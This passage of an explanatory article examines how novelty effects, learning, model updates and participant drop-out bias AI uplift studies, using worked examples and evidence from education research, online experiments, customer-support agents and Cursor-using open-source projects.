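# Novelty effects and drop-out in studies of how much AI helps people

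## What is an AI uplift study, and what can time and drop-out do to it?

An AI uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give some people an AI tool and others a specified alternative, assign both groups the same tasks, and compare the results. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers have run such studies on programmers, lawyers, students, customer-service staff and people attempting biological tasks. Companies use the results to decide whether an AI tool is worth buying. AI developers and governments use them to judge whether a model would give dangerous help to someone planning an attack.

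Both uses depend on what happens after the study ends. Many uplift studies are short-horizon studies, which observe each person for hours or days, too briefly to see habits or skill settle. A tool may become more or less helpful once people have worked with it for months. But people drop out of longer studies, sometimes for reasons connected with the AI itself.

The word "uplift" suggests that performance goes up, but it may not. For that reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for people who run these experiments, avoids the word as a main label. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with people who run such experiments, keeps the word but concedes that it is a misnomer because some studies find no gain.

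### One trial, three estimates

In an invented trial, 200 programmers do the same programming task. Half are randomly assigned to use an AI assistant, and the other 100 form a control group without one. Everyone finishes. The AI group takes 60 minutes on average and the control group takes 80.

The 20-minute difference estimates the treatment effect, which is the gap between how people perform with AI access and how the same people would have performed without it. Nobody can observe both for one person on one task, so researchers use the control group to estimate how the AI group would have performed without access. The comparison is fair because the coin toss puts roughly equal numbers of fast programmers and AI enthusiasts in each group.

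GitHub's own researchers ran an experiment of much the same form. They had 95 developers build a small web server in a two-hour exercise and reported that those with Copilot, the company's coding assistant, finished 55% faster. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, this became the most repeated productivity figure in the material it collected.

Suppose 20 people in the invented trial's AI group never opened the assistant. They were the fastest programmers, who need only 50 minutes with or without it. The other 80 used it and averaged 62.5 minutes, so the group average is still 60. The same trial now gives three different answers.

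- The intention-to-treat estimate compares everyone as assigned, whether or not they used the AI or stayed to the end. It remains 20 minutes.
- The per-protocol estimate keeps only participants who followed the study plan. It sets the 80 users (62.5 minutes) against the control group (80 minutes) and gives 17.5 minutes.
- The complier effect is the gain among people who use the AI when they have it. The control group also contains about 20 very fast programmers, thanks to the coin toss. Without them, the rest of the control group averages 87.5 minutes, so the users gained 25 minutes.

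An analyst cannot identify those 20 people in the control group, but can get the same 25 minutes by dividing the intention-to-treat estimate by the share who used the tool (20 ÷ 0.8). This works only if the offer of AI had no effect on the people who ignored it and nobody in the control group got access to AI.

The first number is useful to a manager who is thinking of buying the assistant for a whole department, because some of the staff there will ignore the assistant too. The 25 minutes is useful to someone who worries about what a determined user could achieve. The 17.5 figure has no obvious use, because it leaves out the fastest people on one side of the comparison but not the other. Drop-out can bias a result in the same way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends the intention-to-treat estimate as the main result, with the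 complier effect as a check.

All of these numbers are relative to the control condition, meaning whatever the control group has in place of the AI. Paskov and colleagues found that this varies widely. Some studies allow a basic internet search, some allow only non-AI tools, and others offer human experts or different software. One of their interviewees pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had Copilot, so even "without AI" needs a definition. The control condition is also hard to enforce. Another interviewee contrasted uplift studies with drug trials, where patients in the control group probably cannot obtain the drug. People in an uplift study can open a chatbot on their phones. Use of AI by people assigned to work without it is called contamination. If the AI helps, contamination makes the measured effect too small.

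### Where the two problems belong

Methodologists separate several kinds of validity, two of which matter most here. Internal validity concerns the comparison inside the study: did AI access really cause the difference between the groups? External validity concerns the step outwards, to other people, tasks, settings and times. (There is also construct validity, which is about whether a measure such as lines of code captures what anyone cares about.)

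Attrition, or drop-out, is the loss of participants, or of their outcome data, after a study has begun. It mainly threatens internal validity, because random assignment balances the two groups at the start but does not keep them balanced. If people leave both groups at the same rate and for reasons unrelated to the work or the tool, the study mainly loses precision. Differential attrition is more dangerous. It occurs when the AI group and the control group differ in how many people leave or in who leaves. This can happen even when both groups lose the same number of people, for example if ten weak performers leave one group and ten strong performers leave the other. When outcomes are missing, analysts can report bounds, which are the lowest and highest effects consistent with the data after allowing for what the missing people might have done.

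Selective participation occurs when people choose, before random assignment, not to enrol or not to submit certain tasks. The groups remain comparable because assignment happens afterwards. However, external validity suffers because the participants and tasks may no longer resemble the workforce or the tasks that the researchers wanted to learn about.

A novelty effect is a change in behaviour or performance that occurs because a tool is new to the user and that fades with use. It is better treated as mainly a threat to external validity, because it limits how well a study's result applies to later use. If people work harder for a week because they have been given a new assistant, then giving them the assistant did cause that week's gain, and the comparison for that week is sound. The mistake is to apply the figure to the following year. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled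 Trials in AI Evaluation* places short study duration under external validity but novelty under internal validity, on the ground that the gain reflects excitement and not the AI. Yet its account of internal validity also says that a sound comparison does not justify concluding that an effect will persist, which supports treating novelty as a problem of external validity.

That step matters a great deal in safety work. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse two questions: how well people can use AI for a task now, and how well they would perform if a company launched the model and users became much better at using AI over the next few years. A short trial can provide good evidence on the first question but almost none on the second.

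### Four things that change as the weeks pass

When a trial runs for three months and the measured effect in the last week differs from the effect in the first, at least four things could be responsible. It helps to distinguish exposure time, which is how long a person has been using the tool, from the calendar date. Someone who joins in June is as new to the tool as someone who joined in March was at the start, but may use a different version of it.

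The novelty effect depends on how long participants have used the tool. It generally raises early results, so a short study would overstate the later benefit. The expectancy effect is a similar change in performance, caused by what participants believe the tool will do. Drug trials control for belief with a dummy pill, but most uplift studies cannot, because participants can see whether they are working with a chatbot. High expectations can inflate results as novelty does, but may not fade at the same speed.

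The user's skill also changes with exposure time, usually moving the measured benefit in the opposite direction from novelty. A learning effect is a lasting change in the benefit a user gets from a tool, caused by practice with it. This practice builds AI literacy, a person's skill at getting useful results from AI tools. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably show little uplift, while the same person might succeed after six months of learning. If so, a short study of novices understates how much AI will later help them. Both groups also get practice at the task itself, but this cancels out of the comparison if both gain equally. A fading novelty effect and a growing learning effect of about the same size may also offset each other, leaving the measured effect steady from week to week.

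The AI model can change during a study because developers update models, safety filters and surrounding software, often without notice. When models improve, an old result underestimates how much AI helps now, but a change can also make the AI less helpful. One researcher in the interviews saw nominally the same model start refusing more requests while the team was planning its experiment. If an update reaches the whole AI group at once, the comparison with the control group can still be valid, but it describes a changing system rather than a fixed one. If the update reaches only some of the group, the participants no longer all receive the same treatment.

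The fourth change is in who is still taking part, and it can raise or lower the measured effect of AI. If people whom AI fails to help drop out of the AI group, those who remain make the tool look better than it is. If struggling people drop out of the control group, the remaining controls are stronger, so the gap between the groups narrows and the AI looks less useful. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses this second case as its example of attrition but wrongly states that it inflates the apparent effect of AI.

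### How researchers run these studies, and for how long

Interviews by Paskov and colleagues, a team led from the research organisation RAND, give the fullest picture of ordinary practice. In July and August 2025 the team spoke to 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies of large language models. They had approached 53 people, starting with researchers who had published studies and then following recommendations. Fourteen of the 16 worked for institutions based in the United States and only one worked for an AI company, so we can learn little from the sample about what developers do in-house.

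The conversations covered 16 distinct studies. Nine had been published, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. The largest group, six studies, was about biology and biological risk, and seven of the 16 dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. All but one were randomised trials with at least an AI group and a control group. The studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. They mostly recruited people who were convenient to reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

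If a study of the median size, 110 participants, splits them into two equal groups and has each person do the task once, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 0.37 standard deviations either way (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how much people's results vary). Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. A typical uplift study could easily miss an effect of that size. If a quarter of the participants then leave, the margin grows to about 0.43 standard deviations, and their leaving may also bias the result.

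Nobody appears to have published figures on how long such studies last. The interviewers asked each researcher over what period the study measured outcomes and how many participants were present at the beginning and at the end, but their paper reports no figures for either. Attrition is also not among the nine main challenges the paper describes. This may be because the interview steered people towards problems specific to AI, whereas drop-out has always been a problem in trials.

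Related fields offer partial counts of how long studies last. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 papers, published between January 2022 and September 2024, on systems in which people work with a language model. Only two studied people using the system in everyday life, one for three days and the other for more than six months. Of the ten studies of learning to program that Maier and colleagues pooled, seven lasted under ten weeks and three lasted longer. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) observes that most research on coding assistants at work looks at immediate productivity or single tasks, but it gives no count.

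Comparing laboratory experiments with studies of real work doesn't isolate the effect of duration. Maier and colleagues found a large average gain in the laboratory (0.73) and much smaller ones in companies (0.19) and open-source projects (0.01), neither of which they could distinguish from zero. Laboratory tasks tend to be shorter, but they also involve no old code to understand and no colleagues to coordinate with, which could contribute to the gap. Studies also measure different outcomes, which makes them harder to compare. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of research on coding assistants, Wittig (2026) counted 187 different markers of productivity and related outcomes, of which a single study typically uses five.

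Many of the longer randomised trials of AI concern feelings and relationships. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that run from three to twelve weeks and track outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 trials in this neighbouring field that found short-term relief of depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect. However, most of the 32 trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks, so the lack of a significant long-term effect may partly be due to a lack of data.

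Scheduling sessions over several weeks gives people more chances to drop out, and even modest demands can lead them to do so. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a field experiment with two trials, each trial lost around 25% of its participants. The researchers attributed this to holidays, competing work and the lack of any payment for finishing. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted essay writing, did pay participants. Of the 342 people who entered, all but 45 supplied usable data from the writing session. At least 138 of the remaining 297 did not return for a later survey, which only 159 people took despite a prize draw for those who did.

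## How does a novelty effect differ from learning?

A novelty effect fades with use, while a learning effect lasts, so a result from someone's first session with an AI tool includes the full novelty effect but almost no learning effect.

### Why the first weeks are unusual

New users often try harder. *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024), a three-week study of an AI writing tool, links this to a stress response. People facing something unfamiliar concentrate more, put up with more trial and error, and tend to think they are performing better. That last tendency is a problem for any study that asks people how useful a tool was without measuring their work.

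People also use a new tool more out of curiosity. A programmer may ask a new assistant for things nobody needs, just to see what it can do. Expectancy effects are probably also strongest at this stage, before the user has seen the tool fail a few times.

People also tend to try the easiest uses first. A lawyer with a new chatbot might begin with a backlog of routine letters, which the chatbot handles well. Once the backlog is gone, the remaining work suits the chatbot less, so the average benefit per task falls even though neither the lawyer nor the chatbot has changed. This can happen only when people choose their own tasks, so a laboratory trial that sets everyone the same tasks may show less fading than a workplace would.

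People learn to get more from AI in several ways, some much slower than others. Within a few sessions, users can improve their prompts by learning how much background to supply and which requests produce usable answers. Learning when to use the tool takes longer, because users have to encounter its failures and recognise them. Someone with good judgement will not use AI for some tasks, so falling use doesn't prove that the benefit is fading. Reorganising work is probably slowest. A team that can draft a report in ten minutes gains little if the draft still waits a week for review, and changing that requires other people's agreement.

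Unfamiliarity can also make early results worse than they would have been without the tool. A new user spends time on menus, failed requests and checking output, and gives up habits that worked well. A one-hour trial may mostly measure these early difficulties. Researchers who run experiments on websites call the later recovery a primacy effect. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a Microsoft paper on such experiments, defines it as growing engagement as people adopt a new technology. In an uplift study, the recovery counts as a learning effect because practice causes it and it lasts.

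### A worked example

Suppose an AI tool raises the share of tasks that people complete correctly. In this invented case the effect after t weeks of use, in percentage points, is

effect(t) = 20 + 15e^(-t/4) - 10e^(-t/12)

The 20 is the lasting benefit. The next term is a novelty bonus that starts at 15 points and halves about every 2.8 weeks. The final term is the loss from inexperience, which starts at 10 points and halves about every 8.3 weeks. The example therefore assumes that novelty fades faster than skill grows.

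| Weeks of use | Novelty bonus | Cost of inexperience | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +15 | -10 | 25 |
| 3 | +7 | -8 | 19 |
| 9 | +2 | -5 | 17 |
| 12 | +1 | -4 | 17 |
| 26 | 0 | -1 | 19 |
| 52 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A one-day study finds 25 points, which overstates the lasting effect by a quarter. A three-month study that tests people in week 12 finds about 17, which is too low. Averaging over all twelve weeks gives 18.4, which is slightly closer but still too low.

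The effect would still have about three points to rise after the three-month study ended. But it moves by less than half a point between weeks 6 and 12, so a research team watching the weekly figures would reasonably conclude that it had settled and trust the result. A study that tested people after about two and a half weeks would get exactly 20, but only because the boost from novelty and the loss from inexperience happen to cancel out then.

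These results depend on how fast skill grows and how fast excitement fades. If skill grew quickly and excitement faded slowly (swapping the 4 and the 12), the effect would be 25 points at the start and 25 again in week 12. The three-month study would then overstate the lasting effect by as much as the one-day study did. A longer study is sure to be closer to the truth only if it lasts until both processes have nearly finished.

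### What education researchers found

Education researchers debated this decades before chatbots. In 1983 the American educational psychologist Richard Clark argued that media such as television and computers do not themselves cause learning. When pupils taught by computer did better than pupils taught conventionally, Clark attributed this to other differences between the classes. The computer lessons might use a better teaching method, or a different teacher might have planned them. Pupils might also work harder because the machine was new, in which case the advantage should shrink as they got used to it.

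Clark's evidence for this shrinkage included a meta-analysis published the same year by James Kulik, Robert Bangert and George Williams (reprinted in Anzalone and Conrad, 1984, *Microcomputers for Basic and Vocational Skills*). The meta-analysis covered 51 evaluations of computer-based teaching in grades 6 to 12. In a typical evaluation, half of a class learned partly by computer, and both halves took the same examination. Across the 48 evaluations with final examination results, computer teaching raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations on average, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 63rd.

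The gains were larger in shorter studies. They averaged 0.56 standard deviations in the eight studies that lasted four weeks or less, 0.30 in the 16 that lasted five to eight weeks, and 0.20 in the 18 that lasted longer.

This looks like novelty wearing off, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Results varied so much among the eight short studies that the gap between the shortest and longest groups (0.36) has a margin of error of about ±0.53. The Kulik group also tested whether twelve study features were linked to examination results. Only length and year of publication reached even the 10% significance level, and about one of the twelve would be expected to do so by chance.

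A more basic problem is that the comparison is between different studies, rather than between early and late tests of the same pupils. A two-week study may differ from a term-long one in ways unrelated to novelty. For example, the shorter study's exam may cover only the few topics the computer taught, where a computer-taught group should do best.

The same data gave little support to Clark's point about teachers, since the average gain was 0.28 when one teacher taught both groups and 0.30 when different teachers did. An earlier meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Computer-based College Teaching* (Kulik, Kulik and Cohen, 1980), pooled 59 evaluations and found a small average gain that had little relationship to the design of the experiments. It was reasonable to suspect a novelty effect with classroom computers, but these reviews could not establish one.

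Kozma (1991), in *Will Media Influence Learning?*, replied to Clark by asking under what conditions a medium influences learning, given what it can do and how teachers use it. That is also a better question to ask about novelty. Pupils' gains have a reason to last if they come from the computer marking each answer at once, but not if they come from the computer being a change from the textbook.

### Why following one group is not enough

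Following the same people for months removes the differences between short and long studies, but it leaves another problem, which we can illustrate by adding to the worked example.

Suppose the developer releases a better model in week 10 that adds five points for every user. The AI group's effect in week 12 is then 22 points instead of 17. A large novelty effect has faded, but the measured effect has fallen only from 25 to 22 because growing skill and the better model have offset most of the loss. The researchers might wrongly conclude that the novelty effect was small and that no learning took place.

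Everybody started on the same day, so they all reached their twelfth week of use in the same calendar week. Any mixture of fading novelty, growing skill and model updates that adds up to the same weekly totals therefore fits the data equally well, and adding participants would not help separate the three effects.

A control group can't correct for model updates, because they affect only the people who use the model. It removes influences that affect both groups, such as an easier batch of tasks in December. In their workshop proposal *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that developers can update AI tools very easily, and they list bug fixes among the practical difficulties of running a tool for months. Researchers can reduce the problem by freezing the model version, if the developer lets them, but that model may be out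 of date by the time the study ends.

### New and experienced users on the same date

Google's search advertising team had the same problem. It wanted to know whether people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them, which it called ads blindness, and whether good advertisements have the opposite effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that these changes in behaviour were small compared with everything else that was changing on the site. They found it practically impossible to correct for the other changes with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

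A simple design for measuring learning shows one group of users the new version of a product for months while another group sees the old one, then gives both groups the same version. Any difference that remains must come from their earlier experience. An uplift study could do the same by giving its control group the AI on the last day. Both groups would then use the same model on the same date, one with three months of practice and the other with none.

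The drawback is that researchers get the answer only at the end. Hohnhold and colleagues tracked the change as it happened by adding a group of newcomers that they replaced every day. Google identified browsers by cookies, which are small files. Each day it drew a fresh random set of browsers from a pool that normally received the old version, and showed them the new one. It compared how people used these browsers with how people used browsers that had received the new version all along. Both groups saw the same page on the same day, so they differed only in past exposure.

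The team followed ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements in this way. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level along a nearly exponential curve, like the terms in the worked example. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the team's conference paper, the quality of the advertisements that people had already seen or clicked drove the change. The results led Google to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half. Short tests might have favoured showing more advertisements, because they ended before users had learned to ignore them.

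Sadeghi and colleagues describe a more general version of the design. Experimenters randomly divide users into several groups and give each group the new feature a week after the previous one. In any week, they can compare the group that has had the feature since the beginning with the group that has just received it.

In the worked example, with the better model in place, the effect in week 12 is 22 points for experienced users and 30 points for people starting that week, a difference of minus 8. Without the update, the effects would have been 17 and 25 points, and the difference would still be minus 8. The update doesn't change the difference as long as it helps new and experienced users equally. If it mainly benefited skilled users, the difference would change.

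But the minus 8 still combines two effects, because experienced users in the example have lost about 14 points of novelty and gained about 6 points through practice. The comparison separates exposure time from the calendar date, but it cannot separate novelty from learning because both depend on exposure time. Sadeghi and colleagues group both under "user-learning". To separate them, a study needs other evidence, such as whether people's prompts improved or whether they spent less effort on each task, or it has to run until the novelty has gone.

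Each extra group also makes the others smaller. Sadeghi and colleagues simulated a 14-day experiment in which the true daily rate of fading was 0.333. With users spread over 14 groups, the ladder design estimated the rate with a standard error of 2.1, which is too large to be useful. A simpler method uses two groups and subtracts the control group's change between the first period and a later one from the treatment group's change over the same time. Its standard error was 0.05.

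The simpler method assumes that only the users' own adjustment changes the feature's effect over time. Sadeghi and colleagues consider large violations rare in their experiments and worry mostly about seasons and weekends. In an uplift study, a model update would violate the assumption, so AI researchers cannot rely on the simpler method unless they hold the model fixed. The more robust design, however, needs many participants to give precise results. If a study with 110 participants, the median in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, split them equally into no AI, early AI and late AI groups, the comparison between early and late users would have a margin of error of about ±0.46 standard deviations.

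### A fading effect can have other causes

Even a clear decline in an effect over time may have little to do with excitement. In an experiment on the MSN homepage, Microsoft replaced a button that opened the Outlook.com email site with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button beside it by 27%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. The increase for the email button then shrank rapidly from day to day.

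Sadeghi and colleagues believe the button confused people. Users kept clicking because it no longer did what they expected, tried the neighbouring button, and eventually gave up. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying them further. A count of prompts sent to an AI assistant could mislead in the same way, since people send more prompts when the first answer is bad.

Another example from Sadeghi and colleagues is less convincing. After an update to a Microsoft application, the treatment group saw a special page about the changes the first time they opened it, while the control group saw the regular page with a small notice. Each group had about 300,000 people. Views of the regular page were 5.07% lower in the treatment group over the first three days, but only 1.23% lower by week 3. They treat this shrinking difference as user-learning, but the special page appeared only once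 and both groups saw the same thing afterwards, so the difference would have shrunk even if nobody had learned anything.

They also conclude that the change had no long-term impact, because the week 3 figure was not statistically significant, but the data are also consistent with a loss of nearly 3%. Data from 600,000 people could not show whether a small effect had vanished, so an uplift study with 50 people in each group is very unlikely to.

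Researchers at LinkedIn examined the daily results of thousands of experiments, then built software to detect novelty effects. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) reports that most of the teams whose experiments the software flagged had not expected a novelty effect. These effects were most common after big redesigns that people explored in the first few days, after changes to notifications, and in recommendation systems with a limited supply of suggestions, such as those that suggest people a user may know. A limited supply is like the lawyer's backlog of routine letters, because users may take the best suggestions first. The paper also warns that experiments started at a weekend can produce a curve very similar to that of a novelty effect.

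Sorting people by how many days they have used a tool can also mislead. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that the users with the most days of use are probably the most loyal. If the tool helps loyal users more, the benefit will seem to grow with experience even if no individual's benefit changes. The same-date comparison avoids this problem only if experimenters assign the starting dates at random and keep everyone in the analysis.

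### Small studies of AI use over several weeks

Website experiments have huge samples, but they measure clicks, so they address the question much less directly than the very small studies that follow people working with AI for weeks.

*Not Just Novelty* tested whether an AI tool's appeal would last with repeated use. An earlier study of ten people had found that the tool reduced the mental effort of writing the opening of a Twitter thread about science, but each person had used it in only one 60-minute session. Long and colleagues recruited 13 computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students, and asked each to write ten openings in ten sessions over three weeks. One left after the first day. The tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and led the writer through seven steps, from everyday examples of a topic to a finished draft. Users could also edit the prompt behind each step.

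Participants took an average of 4.27 sessions to become familiar with the tool. Their ratings of its usefulness were high from the start, and were 12.1% higher after that point than before it. Almost all the increase came from prompt editing, whose rating rose by 11.4%. Users edited the prompts to keep the output relevant, to steer the story and its style, and to save time. An option to feed their own earlier writing back into the tool brought no significant benefit.

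This is decent evidence that people can learn to get more from a tool, and it identifies how they did it. It is weaker evidence that there was no novelty effect, because the total would also rise if learning outweighed fading novelty. The ratings of the other features stayed flat, which counts somewhat against novelty, but half of the participants already used language models weekly and one used them daily, so mostly only the seven-step procedure was new to them. Ten sessions of about 20 minutes also add up to little more than three hours of use. The study had no control group, and ratings of usefulness don't measure whether the writing improved.

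A more recent experiment, reported in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had a control group and an objective outcome, although the AI motivated people and did not help them perform the task. The experiment tested AI self-modelling, which shows people a convincing version of themselves doing better. The software made videos of 30 to 40 seconds that put each participant's face on the body of a fitter person exercising. Another version played encouraging messages in a clone of the participant's voice.

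The researchers first ran a one-week trial with 28 people in three groups. The videos improved exercise performance. The voice messages had no significant effect, but with only nine or ten people per group, the trial could have missed a large benefit. A four-week trial with 31 people then compared the videos with a control condition. The video group performed at a higher level throughout, but its improvement slowed after about two weeks.

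The video group kept its lead as the videos became familiar, though the lead grew more slowly. If the benefit had been only a novelty effect, the lead should have shrunk. In interviews, participants described getting used to the videos, which He and colleagues call habituation, but also adopting the fitter self as a goal of their own, which they call internalisation.

Exercise may be a special case, because two weeks of extra effort make people fitter and the fitness outlasts the excitement. Similarly, a programmer who experiments eagerly with a new AI assistant for two weeks may keep the skills after losing the enthusiasm, in which case novelty has caused some of the learning. The formula in the worked example leaves this out because it adds novelty and learning as separate terms.

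People can also stop using a tool once its novelty wears off. He and colleagues cite a ten-month field study of an activity tracker in which only 38% of participants continued after the first week. A measurement of the tracker's benefit in the tenth month would have included only the people who still liked it.

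## Do gains at work last beyond the first months?

Gains have lasted in several workplaces. Customer-support agents kept their gains for as long as researchers followed them, office workers saved time on email throughout a six-month trial, and programmers at one software company produced more the longer they had used AI. In open-source software, however, an increase in speed disappeared within two months.

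Of these four results, only the one on email comes mainly from random assignment. The other three come from comparing people or projects that adopted AI with others that did not, so the method of comparison matters almost as much as the length of the study.

### Support agents over several months

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large seller of business software. Most worked in the Philippines. An AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, and 1,636 agents had it at some point during the study.

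Managers chose which agents got the assistant and when, within limits on budget and training sessions. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore be misleading. Agents who later got the assistant were resolving about 2.0 customer problems an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among people without the tool from the change among people who got it. Suppose users went from solving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5, while non-users went from 1.7 to 1.9. The estimated effect would be 0.5 minus 0.2, or 0.3 problems an hour.

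The subtraction removes stable differences between people and anything that affects everyone, such as tax season. It gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the groups followed the same trend before the tool was introduced, but that doesn't prove they would have continued to.

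By this method, the assistant helped agents resolve 0.30 more problems an hour, or 15%. To track the gain over time, the researchers ran an event study, which estimates a separate effect for each month, counted from when each person got the tool. Output jumped in the first month, rose slightly more in the second and then stayed level until the data ended.

Gains could still have stayed level because a novelty effect faded while skill grew. But agents followed more of the AI's suggestions over time, which fading excitement would not produce. The third of agents who were least receptive at first followed under 20% of suggestions, but their rate had risen by more than half by month five. Rising use does not prove rising benefit, since the most skilled agents also followed more suggestions over time even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. Software improvements probably didn't mask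 a decline either, because agents who got a later version of the assistant gained about as much in their first month as those who got an earlier one.

Technical failures allowed a more direct test of learning. The assistant occasionally stopped working for minutes or hours. During these outages, agents who had been using it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before they got it. The gain was small after one month of use but clear after three. Excitement about a tool can't explain extra speed while the tool is off, so the agents had apparently learned from its suggestions. Those who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement, but those who had often ignored them did not.

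The size of that result is doubtful. When the assistant was working, chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before, and losing it is unlikely to have made agents even faster. Outages were rare, which makes the estimates imprecise, and customers who wrote in during them may have had easier problems.

### How staff turnover changes who is measured

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of support agents leave each year. Among agents in their first six months, turnover was about 10 percentage points lower for those with access to the assistant, from a base of 25%. The researchers treat this figure with caution because the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

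Comparing each agent with their own earlier output keeps the average from rising simply because weak agents leave. But a fading effect could still look level if the agents who gained least from the AI left soonest, because the later months of the event study don't include agents who have left. The researchers checked this for the use of suggestions, which still rose within individual agents.

The company had paid for a fixed number of AI users, so when one left, a new agent took the place. An agent who has the assistant from the first day has no earlier output to compare with, so the 15% figure depends mainly on agents who had already worked for a while without the AI. That figure may understate how much the assistant helps new recruits, because the least experienced agents gained the most. After two months, agents who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 problems an hour,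 a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

### Why different starting dates can mislead

The support agents got their tool on different dates, a pattern called staggered adoption. For years, researchers usually analysed such data with two-way fixed effects, a regression with a baseline for each person, another for each month and a single number for the effect of the tool. Its estimate can be badly wrong when the effect changes with how long people have had the tool.

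In an invented example, two teams of equal size each produce 100 units a month. The early team gets an AI tool in month 2 and the late team gets it in month 3. The tool adds 10 units in a team's first month of use and 30 in its second.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Late team | 100 | 100 | 110 |

The older method in effect averages two comparisons. Between months 1 and 2, the early team's output rises by 10 units and the late team's does not change, so the estimated effect is 10. Between months 2 and 3, the late team's output rises by 10, but the output of the early team, now used as the control group, rises by 20 because its benefit is still growing. The estimated effect is therefore minus 10. The two estimates average to zero, although the tool raised output every time a team used it, by 17 units on average.

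Now suppose the benefit fades from 30 units in the first month of use to 10 in the second. The first comparison gives 30. In the second, the late team gains 30 while the early team loses 20, a difference of 50. The older method then gives an estimate of 40, which is higher than the true benefit in either month.

In this example, the method hides a benefit that grows with practice and exaggerates one that fades as the novelty wears off. Anyone trying to tell the two apart would do better to avoid it, or at least to check its results against a more reliable method.

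Newer methods use as controls only people who do not yet have the tool. One of them, by the economists Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, uses data from these controls to predict what each adopter would have done without the tool, then subtracts the prediction from what the adopter actually did. In the example, such a method gives the correct answer of 10 for month 2 but no answer for month 3, because by then everyone has the tool. Long studies therefore need some people who never adopt the tool, and those people may be unusual.

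Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried several of the newer methods and got results similar to those of the older one, as one would expect if the effect changed little after the first month.

### Open-source projects that sped up and slowed down again

The clearest example of gains fading comes from a study of Cursor, a code editor whose AI can change many files at once. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared 806 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 projects that had similar histories but did not adopt it. They dated each adoption by the first Cursor settings file in the project's records and followed both groups until August 2025. Many of the projects were small, and the median adopter had three contributors.

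In the first month, adopters' commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 55% and the lines of code they added rose three- to fivefold. In the second month, commits were up by 14.5%. After that, neither measure showed a significant gain.

The side effects lasted. Over the whole period after adoption, an automated checker gave 30% more warnings about the adopters' code than it would have without Cursor, and the code was 42% more complex (harder for a person to follow). He and colleagues used the method of Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, so the problem in the worked example does not explain the fade.

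Novelty might explain why the gains from Cursor faded. Developers may have tried it first on the tasks where AI does best, such as quick prototypes, and then run out of such tasks or lost interest. He and colleagues consider a cycle of excitement, frustration and abandonment highly plausible, but project records don't directly show how the developers felt.

The worsening code probably contributed too, since complicated code takes longer to change. The researchers estimated how the state of a project's code in one month affects output in the next. They concluded that complexity would have to rise about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the boost from Cursor. The actual increases were far smaller. By their estimate, the 42% rise in complexity would cut the lines added each month by about 22%, which is a serious loss for a project but too small to cancel a gain of several hundred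 per cent.

Some projects may have stopped using Cursor. The settings file shows that somebody tried it, but not that anyone was still using it three months later, so the result is closer to an intention-to-treat estimate than to the effect of continued use. When He and colleagues kept only the months in which somebody had edited the Cursor settings, they still found a gain in speed. This suggests that the gain faded partly because projects stopped using the tool. However, editing the settings is part of working on the project, so the test favours busy months.

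Open-source projects also become inactive for reasons unrelated to AI, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only months with at least one commit, then only months with at least ten. The effects were weaker, but the early burst and the lasting rise in complexity remained.

Another possible explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that people install Cursor because they are about to start a large piece of work. Output would then surge in the month of adoption and fall back afterwards even if the tool had no effect. Matching projects on their earlier activity does not correct for this if the surge begins in the month of adoption.

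Results from the first month were clearly a poor guide to those from the fourth. The reason is much less certain, but the data support abandonment at least as strongly as a novelty effect.

### A company that set out to double its output

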